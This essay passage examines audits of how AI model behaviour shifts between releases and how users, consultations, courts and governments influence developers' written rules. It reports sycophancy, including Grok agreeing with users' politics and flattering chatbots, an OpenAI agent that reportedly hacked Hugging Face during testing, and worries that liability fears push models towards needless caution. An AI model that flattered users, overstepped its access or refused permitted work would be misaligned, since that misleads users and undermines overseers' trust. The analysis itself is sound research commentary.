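Anyone can download open models, so an auditor can keep an old version and test it again. In *The Moving Target* (July 2026), Fan, Li and colleagues tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five 200-question tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.22 in a simulation with no real change.

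Scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons, so later models weren't reliably better. Mistral's score for truthfulness barely changed, going from 50.8% to 51.2% to 50.0%, while Gemma's score on one fairness test went from 31.7% to 30.3% and then jumped to 65.0%.

Fan and colleagues warn that four product lines are too few to support most of the finer patterns in their data, and that another 200 questions might give different results. They also modified four of the five tests, and none of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They mainly conclude that nobody should assume a score for one generation still applies to the next, which is a modest and well-supported claim.

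Their results don't isolate post-training, because the developers often changed the pretraining data, and sometimes the size of the model, at the same time. Truthfulness scores on the multiple-choice test fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation, while people in the PRISM survey overwhelmingly wanted models to be factual. If the test reflects how truthful the models are in conversation, they were becoming less truthful even though users wanted the opposite.

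### Whom Grok agrees with

An average score can stay the same between releases even when every user gets a different answer. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, a model that scores 9 with liberals and 1 with conservatives has the same average as one that scores 5 with both.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) uses a test that avoids this problem. A scripted user reveals a political view in conversation, asks a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and presses twice for a direct answer. Only the user's view varies, and it is assigned at random. Other models score any position the AI system takes, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The main study used 7,500 conversations with six AI systems in July 2026, including xAI's Grok 4.3. Timoneda had kept conversations from February in which Grok 3 went through the same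 script.

If refusals count as 5, Grok's average on abortion changed little between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, from 5.10 to 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still tended to agree with conservative users, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones. But it had stopped agreeing with liberal users, averaging 4.7, 4.6 and 3.9 at the three stages of questioning.

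The new version also took a position more often. It did so in its first answer to 34% of strongly liberal users, while Grok 3 did so in at most 8% of its first answers.

Some of the averages in this comparison rest on very few answers, including only two from Grok 3 to strong conservatives. GPT-5.5 was the only model that scored the answers. Timoneda did not preregister the February test, and nobody can repeat it because Grok 3 is no longer available. Still, small differences in scoring could not explain a fall from 9.2 to below 5.

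Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change, though it fits Elon Musk's public statements. It is also unclear whether the change brought Grok closer to what its users want. It made Grok worse for liberals who want agreement but may have made it better for those who dislike flattery. Timoneda used scripted users, so the test can't show which group is larger among Grok's real users.

### Three findings that failed further tests

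Researchers can study the effects of post-training by comparing a model before and after it, or by comparing different developers' post-trained versions of the same pretrained model. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) did both in *From Leniency to Suspicion*. They showed models real political claims attributed to invented posters and tested whether post-training made the models more likely to call a claim false when the poster was, for example, a line cook rather than an accountant.

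The only models tested that doubted people with lower-status jobs more were those trained with Tülu-3, an openly published post-training recipe, or a close relative of it. One of these started from a Llama model that Meta had also post-trained, and Meta's version showed no such effect. This is good evidence that the recipe caused the difference, but the effect was less than one percentage point. None of the seven commercial models tested showed it.

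Earlier in the project, AlDahoul and Zaki had three apparent findings that further tests did not support. One came from an adjustment that seemed reasonable. Post-training made the models better at telling true claims from false ones, so the researchers scaled up the original bias to match before measuring the change. In a hypothetical example, a bias that goes from −0.04 to −0.03 has changed by 0.01, but multiplying the first figure by 2.5 makes it −0.10 and the apparent change 0.07. In one real case, the adjustment increased the measured change from 0.011 to 0.069. On new claims, the unadjusted change was −0.007.

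Another problem was that training changed how models reacted to irrelevant details. An emoji showing the poster's favourite colour shifted the results by up to 0.029, as much as the poster's job did. AlDahoul and Zaki now count an effect only if it stands out from the change in reactions to star signs, pets and other such details.

The last problem was that some models couldn't do the task. Five of the 11 tested failed basic checks. Some could barely tell true claims from false ones, and others ignored a poster's record of false claims. Their results still looked like evidence of bias.

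Audits of chatbots rarely include irrelevant details for comparison. For example, the simulation by Fan and colleagues accounts for chance variation in the answers but not for the unintended shifts that retraining can cause. Some of their 8 points may reflect such shifts, which the developer did not notice and no user requested.

### OpenAI's test of its own models

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well its models follow its behaviour specification, the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a note on what would count as compliance, then grades the tested model's answer from 1 to 7. It grades each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

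| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

If the prompts are independent, compliance almost certainly improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking, because their scores differ by more than seven standard errors. The difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is only about one standard error, so these scores are not good evidence that compliance has risen or fallen since GPT-5.

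Some of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The company considers this effect small. Guo and Wolfe also warn against reading much into the absolute scores, because the test doesn't weight its prompts by how important or common they are. The test covers simple, everyday requests in text and leaves out attempts to trick the model.

GPT-5 Thinking is both the grader and the model with the highest score. If it misreads a rule when it answers, it may misread the same rule when it grades. OpenAI's staff checked the notes on compliance against human judgements of sample answers, which should catch some of these errors but probably not all.

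A more basic problem is that OpenAI writes the rules and the prompts, supplies the grader and decides what to publish. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI says it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document may be right if the rule was bad, but a higher score wouldn't show which of the two had changed.

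Outsiders can run similar tests. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against published specifications, also with language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice. A developer with undemanding rules would score well on such a test, so the results can't rank companies by how well their models behave. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they ensure this, which would give outsiders more to check.

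But a model can follow the rules without giving users what they want. In one of OpenAI's test conversations, a business has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The model passes if it writes one. Businesses do need their instructions to hold, but the user still doesn't get what they asked for. Some users also fought to get GPT-4o back, although it has the lowest score in the table.

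### Measuring the model and its users together

These audits all measure what a model does, but none measures what its users wanted at the same time. They can therefore show that a model changed, but not that it came closer to what its users wanted. Suppose an audit finds that a model's warmth rose from 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale. The change would bring the model closer to what users wanted if they preferred a warmth of 8, but further from it if they preferred 4.

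| Warmth users wanted, before and after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 7, then 7 | 2 points too cold | 1 point too cold |
| 5, then 5 | None | 1 point too warm |
| 5, then 6 | None | None |
| 6, then 8 | 1 point too cold | 2 points too cold |

To distinguish them, researchers would have to study users and models on the same schedule. Shortly before a release, they would ask a random sample of users, as pollsters do, whether the model shows too much, too little or about the right amount of perhaps 20 kinds of behaviour. They would ask before the release because people get used to a new model. If 30% of 1,000 users said "too warm" and 20% said "too cold", the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is precise enough to be useful.

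The researchers would then give the old and new versions the same prompts, running the old one twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance. They would also track features that hardly anyone cares about, such as how often the model uses semicolons, to see how far behaviour drifts without anyone intending it. Finally, some of the surveyed users would rate answers from both versions without knowing which was which. If the auditor's score for warmth went up but users noticed no difference, the auditor would have been measuring something other than the warmth users perceive.

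The policy equation from the thermostat models then applies to behaviours instead of budgets:

$$\Delta Y_k = \rho + \beta R_k + e_k$$

Here R is the share of users who wanted more of behaviour k minus the share who wanted less, ΔY is how much the behaviour changed, and the other terms are as before. If β is positive, the model tended to move in the direction users wanted. The following invented results illustrate this, with changes on a ten-point scale.

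| Behaviour | Net share of users wanting more | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | +15 points | +0.4 |
| Humour | +5 points | 0 |
| Warmth | −10 points | +0.6 |
| Caveats | −25 points | −0.8 |

For every 10 points of extra demand, a behaviour rose by about 0.23 points more, so overall this model moved in the direction users wanted. But it became warmer when users wanted it cooler, which an overall slope would not show. Four behaviours are far too few for a firm estimate. Twenty behaviours over five releases would give 100 observations, though changes within one release aren't fully independent.

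As with governments, a positive slope wouldn't prove that the developer was responding to users, because its own preferences might happen to match theirs. The most informative behaviours would be those where users' wishes conflict with the developer's written rules. If most users wanted more praise and the specification called for less, the change in flattery between releases would show which of the two the model had moved towards. This method could be combined with Timoneda's by recruiting liberals and conservatives, asking each group whether it wants the model to agree with its politics, and checking which group's wishes the next release came closer to meeting.

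Outsiders could do much of this work with a survey company and access to the models. Unlike developers, they would have trouble drawing a random sample of users, and they might have to test an API version that behaves differently from the one in the app. Whoever does the audit has to start before a release, because the old model may not be available afterwards, as Timoneda found with Grok 3.

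## Written rules, public consultation and outside pressure

An audit can show that a model has moved away from what its users want, but only the developer can retrain it. Everyone else has to influence the developer by commenting on its written rules, joining a consultation, complaining, switching to a competitor or going to court.

### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments discuss the proposals, and a broad group of them approves the final text. When OpenAI described this procedure in March 2026, it said dozens of people had written parts of the document. Most revisions respond to public feedback, problems that staff notice during development, changes in safety policy, or new products and abilities.

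Users can therefore prompt a revision but have no part in approving it. OpenAI usually aims for the Model Spec to describe model behaviour zero to three months in the future. This keeps the document realistic, but it also means a popular request may not appear there until OpenAI has near-term plans to act on it.

Even so, training does not always match the written rules. OpenAI may write a rule after it has trained its latest model, and no training can cover every situation. Training can also accidentally teach something that conflicts with the rules, or teach the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might learn to express doubt because raters like modest phrasing, and then express doubt even about questions it reliably answers correctly. Waiting for the next model solves only the timing problem.

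The Model Spec also sets how readily a model should adapt to each user. A model can adjust its tone and style in response to hints, so someone who writes short, cool messages may get short, cool replies without asking for them. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, which change only if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI's reason is that an explicit request ensures the user knows about the change.

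### From ten pages to five values

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and invited the public to comment on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*. The February 2025 version was 63 pages long, up from 10, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*.

| Version | Main features |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Objectives, rules and default behaviours |
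| February 2025 | Far more detail, and a new emphasis on freedom to discuss any idea |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarifications about teenagers, and a section on what the models can and can't do |
| 29 October 2026 | Five values, new guidance on context and human agency, and far fewer style rules |

OpenAI's goals changed less than its rules did. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February version, lists three goals: to give users and businesses useful models, prevent serious harm and protect the company's licence to operate. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) opens with the same three goals.

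OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, describes the latest rewrite of its Model Spec. The rewrite's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions run out. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that the rewrite also followed growing scrutiny after one of the company's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Neither explanation involves a change in what ChatGPT's users want.

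The change that matters most to ordinary users is that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. It wants style to follow each person's language, culture and tastes, which the model infers from the user's comments and the context (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026)). This is an appealing way to avoid choosing one default for millions of people who disagree, but comments made during a conversation are immediate reactions, which in experiments favoured flattery. OpenAI has kept one safeguard, a rule that a model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)).

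OpenAI still chooses a default style for new users. On the day it published the rewrite, it made GPT-6 Luna's answers shorter and less flattering for everyone on the free plan. A user who finds ChatGPT too gushing or too curt now has fewer published rules to cite.

Some of what OpenAI removed arguably went beyond style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objected to the loss of whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which a user could override only by asking explicitly. Users can now also override the rule on controlling side effects (unintended consequences of the model's actions). Still, thezvi judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

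### Which request should count

The new Model Spec explains more fully than before which of a person's wishes a model should follow. For example, someone who dictates an angry email might regret sending it. OpenAI wants the model to mention this where appropriate and help her reflect, but to leave the decision to her instead of acting on its own prediction of what she would decide.

The case is harder when a user has already reflected on what she wants. She might tell ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later ask for a chocolate fondant. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception and place the order if she says yes. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask.

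This seems about right for dessert, though her considered preference gets her only one question, which she can dismiss in a second. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the earlier instruction slow to undo. A recovering gambler would have a stronger case for this than someone with a sweet tooth. But a model that refused her new instruction would have to judge whether she was weakening or had sincerely changed her mind, and the two can look the same in a chat.

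OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as its new rulebook describes. It has asked the public where they disagree with the balance the rulebook strikes, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Most people who respond will already follow AI policy closely, so OpenAI would need to recruit a sample to hear from others.

### A thousand people and rules they never read

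OpenAI had recruited such a sample the year before for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. All of them could read English, but they could explain their answers in their own language.

For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and gave their reasons. They also scored a list of criteria for judging the answers and added their own criteria. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover a realistic range of opinion, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

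OpenAI gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same answers the participants ranked, using the document's rules. The participants, who never read the Model Spec, agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

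Whether 80% is good depends on how much the participants agreed with each other. If they split 80-20 on every pair of answers, a ranker that always sided with the majority would agree with them 80% of the time, and no ranker could do better. If they were unanimous on every pair, a ranker that scored 80% would have got one pair in five wrong, and better rules could satisfy everybody.

The ranker might also have agreed with participants fairly often without seeing the Model Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained it on data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how it interpreted the rules. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers with no rules, and again with several rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80% both times, the figure would be weak evidence about the rules.

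The researchers used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the rules, and kept the drafts that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed, but no researcher could read a million people's responses this way.

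OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It updated its guidelines on political content, among others, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI was less likely to adopt proposals about rules that users and businesses can't override.

Reviewers also considered risks that participants couldn't see. Someone judging a single conversation might accept a political message tailored to one voter without thinking about how millions of such messages would affect an election, or approve of erotica without considering children's safety. These are good reasons for caution, but they would justify refusing almost any proposal, because they concern things OpenAI hadn't asked about.

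OpenAI could have put these concerns to the participants and asked whether they still wanted the change. It admits it didn't check even its final proposals with them, so the wording may not match what they meant. In pilot studies for the February 2025 version, it had shown people proposed rules as well as examples of behaviour, so a second round seems feasible. The study also looked only at changes to the document, so it can't show whether any model later answered differently.

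### Consultations at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had already gone further and trained a model on the public's rules. In 2023, it ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to shape technology. About 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could write new ones for others to vote on. They proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes.

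The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then wrote a constitution from the remaining statements that had broad support across opinion groups. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. They trained one small model on each document. The two models performed about equally well in language and maths, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

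Requiring broad support protected minorities from rules they strongly opposed. It also excluded the most contested questions, including whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty. Users still ask about these questions, so someone at the company had to decide how the model should answer.

These were research models, not products. The experiment's lasting effect on Claude was modest. Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which was released in March 2024.

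For its current constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic instead consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. It said it would probably keep seeking comments from specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. A philosopher may well spot a contradiction that a thousand randomly chosen people would miss, but wouldn't know from philosophy how long users want answers to be or how many dislike being corrected.

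In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online forum about chatbots. Participants received briefing materials, discussed proposals in small groups, questioned experts, and answered a survey before and after the forum. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave in human-like ways or use past conversations, as long as people know about it.

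The answers people give after discussion are closer to their considered preferences than a heart or thumbs-up reaction. But Meta later judged its AI characters by engagement.

| Consultation | Who set the agenda | Who decided | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, by choosing prompts and answers | OpenAI's reviewers | Unclear, as the study covered only changes to the rules |
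| Anthropic, 2023 | Researchers, with additions by participants | Participants by vote, after researchers filtered the statements | Less bias in a research model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hard to separate from the effect of the company's own ideas |
| Meta, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | Meta | Hard to trace to the forum |

All four consultations concerned principles, but much of a model's behaviour depends on decisions that never appear in a written rule. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should have a say at every stage, from whether to build a system to the choice of data, labels and training objectives. In Meta's training on hearts, for example, the choice between a weight of 0.1 and one of 0.3 determined how often a chatbot said goodbye too early. A forum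 that endorsed friendly chatbots would have left that choice entirely to the staff.

Consulting the public about weights would be difficult, since few people could say whether they preferred 0.1 or 0.3. But they could compare conversations with models trained at each setting, and the developer could explain the trade-offs of each. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest that organisations with technical expertise could represent the public in some of these decisions.

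### Leaving and complaining

Users who don't want to wait for a consultation can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how companies and other organisations learn that they are getting worse.

There is a good case for relying on users' freedom to switch to a competitor. A dissatisfied user can switch chatbots within minutes, often for free, without organising a campaign or explaining why. A developer can ignore a consultation more easily than a fall in revenue. Competition also allows people with different tastes to use different models, so they don't have to agree on one default.

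Developers now also compete partly on their published principles. Constantin noted that Microsoft released its own AI rulebook in September 2026, and a careful customer could compare it with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But few customers will read documents this long, and those who do will learn what each company intends rather than how its models behave.

Leaving an AI product is harder for people whose employer chose it or whose chatbot remembers years of their conversations. Leaving also achieves little if competitors share the same fault. Hirschman worried that such companies would exchange unhappy customers. Suppose two developers each have a million users, and both of their models flatter people. If 50,000 users leave each developer every year because of the flattery and join the other, both still have a million users and neither sees a reason to change.

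Some evidence supports this worry. All 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards the same secular, self-expressive values, so a user with traditional values could have switched models many times without finding one that suited her.

Competition can also push a developer away from what most of its users want, because it makes the developer attend to those most likely to leave. Suppose 80 of a developer's 100 users would prefer a franker model but would stay either way, while the other 20 would leave if the flattery stopped. The developer would keep all 100 users with a flattering model but only 80 with a frank one. A monopolist would risk losing fewer users by choosing frankness, but it would also have less reason to care what users wanted.

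A company learns more from complaints than from departures, because a complaint such as "It agrees with everything I say" identifies the fault. But Hirschman noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives a company of its best critics. In August 2025, the people who wanted GPT-4o back were useful to OpenAI because they stayed long enough to explain what they missed. Paying customers can back up such complaints by threatening to leave, but the same threat from a free user carries less weight because losing that user saves the company money, at least in the short run.

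People who don't use a model but are affected by it can't threaten to leave. If a flattering chatbot convinces a man that he owes his sister no apology, he may remain a happy subscriber, and his sister has no subscription to cancel.

### Courts and governments

Public authorities can act for people in her position and for users who approved of an answer that later harmed them. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers, including outside audits. In mid-October 2026, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI over sycophancy.

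A lawsuit can take account of harm that appears only after a user has rated an answer. Parties to American civil cases can also usually demand relevant documents from each other, so a suit could reveal figures OpenAI hasn't published, such as how users rated the sycophantic GPT-4o update before and after its withdrawal.

Whether a company broke the law, which is what a court decides, is a much narrower question than whether its model suits its users. Fear of liability may also make developers too cautious. The legally safest answer is often a guarded one that sends the user to a professional, whereas in March 2026 OpenAI was advertising fewer caveats and fewer unhelpful refusals.

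It is too early to credit Arizona's lawsuit with changing ChatGPT. OpenAI reduced flattery in GPT-6 Luna two weeks after the suit, but it had been working on the problem for eighteen months, and two weeks is very little time to train, test and release an update.

Governments also make demands about how models handle politics. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to models the government buys, but a company that does not want to maintain a separate model for officials might change the one everybody uses.

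OpenAI's rules on objectivity are similar. Under the October 2026 rewrite, a user who has described herself as a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless she asks for a partisan account. The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI gave in to pressure, since it had emphasised avoiding political agendas in February 2025, five months before the order. However, that was three weeks after Trump took office.

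The government and many users may both want chatbots to be neutral. Participants in OpenAI's consultation largely agreed with its principles on objectivity but agreed less on political content, which suggests that people can support neutrality and still dispute what a neutral answer looks like. Whoever decides what counts as neutral has considerable power over the model, and a government that spends heavily on AI has its own interest in how a chatbot describes its policies.

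Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" rather than neutrality. A developer that follows such a rule may be responding quickly and accurately to the government while moving further from what some of its users want.

### Whether users should have binding power

In every consultation described here, the company could have ignored the result. The main argument for giving users binding power is that developers have their own interests. Longer conversations may bring in revenue, and shorter answers cost less to produce. OpenAI has promised to optimise its models' answers for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. But outsiders can't inspect the training, and the staff who made the promise can revise it. Users with a vote could at least stop the company from withdrawing it.

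Written rules matter more as models take on more work. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post about the February 2025 version, thezvi warned that anyone who controlled the top level of rules could direct the whole system toward any goal. Bachmann and colleagues object more generally that a small number of people currently make many of the consequential choices in AI development. They argue that even the question of whose preferences should count for more should be decided democratically, perhaps by a council that takes advice from experts.

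Opponents can point out that users might vote for things they would later regret. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a majority chose the flattering model. Users could also vote for changes that help themselves but harm others, for instance by loosening privacy rules that protect the people they talk about. The company would still be legally responsible for the results. Votes also take time, whereas OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update within days.

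Public votes can also fail in practice because too few people take part, as happened at Facebook. From 2009, the company let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to accept the result if 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 88% of voters opposed the company's proposals, which included abolishing the voting system. But only about 670,000 people voted, far short of the roughly 300 million required, so Facebook treated the result as advisory and went ahead.

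A lower threshold would have made the vote binding, but it would also have let fewer than one user in a thousand decide for everyone else. Those who voted may have cared and known more than other users, or they may just have been the people campaigners reached.

Drawing participants by lot avoids this problem. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Like Trump's order, the plan relies on the government's buying power, but citizens rather than officials would choose the rules.

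The training would help members form considered views, and choosing between complete documents would avoid the contradictions that can arise from voting on each rule separately. But the AI companies would probably write many of the drafts, and so keep much of their control over the agenda. A hundred people is also a small sample. If 55% of Americans favoured a position, a randomly drawn council would still lack a majority for it nearly one time in five. The council would also represent American citizens, while most of these companies serve users all over the world.

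Binding votes seem most defensible for defaults that mainly affect the person using the model and are easy to reverse, such as response length or emoji. They are much harder to justify for rules about weapons or other people's privacy. Warmth is harder to classify, because it affects how much people rely on a chatbot, and a flattering chatbot can harm their relationships with others.

A more modest reform would leave the decision with the developer but require it to publish every proposal that most participants supported, explain why it rejected any of them, and let the participants judge the final wording. This would take OpenAI little extra work, since it already publishes data from its consultation. In August 2025, for example, the participants could have read the company's worries about mass political persuasion and said whether those worries changed their minds.
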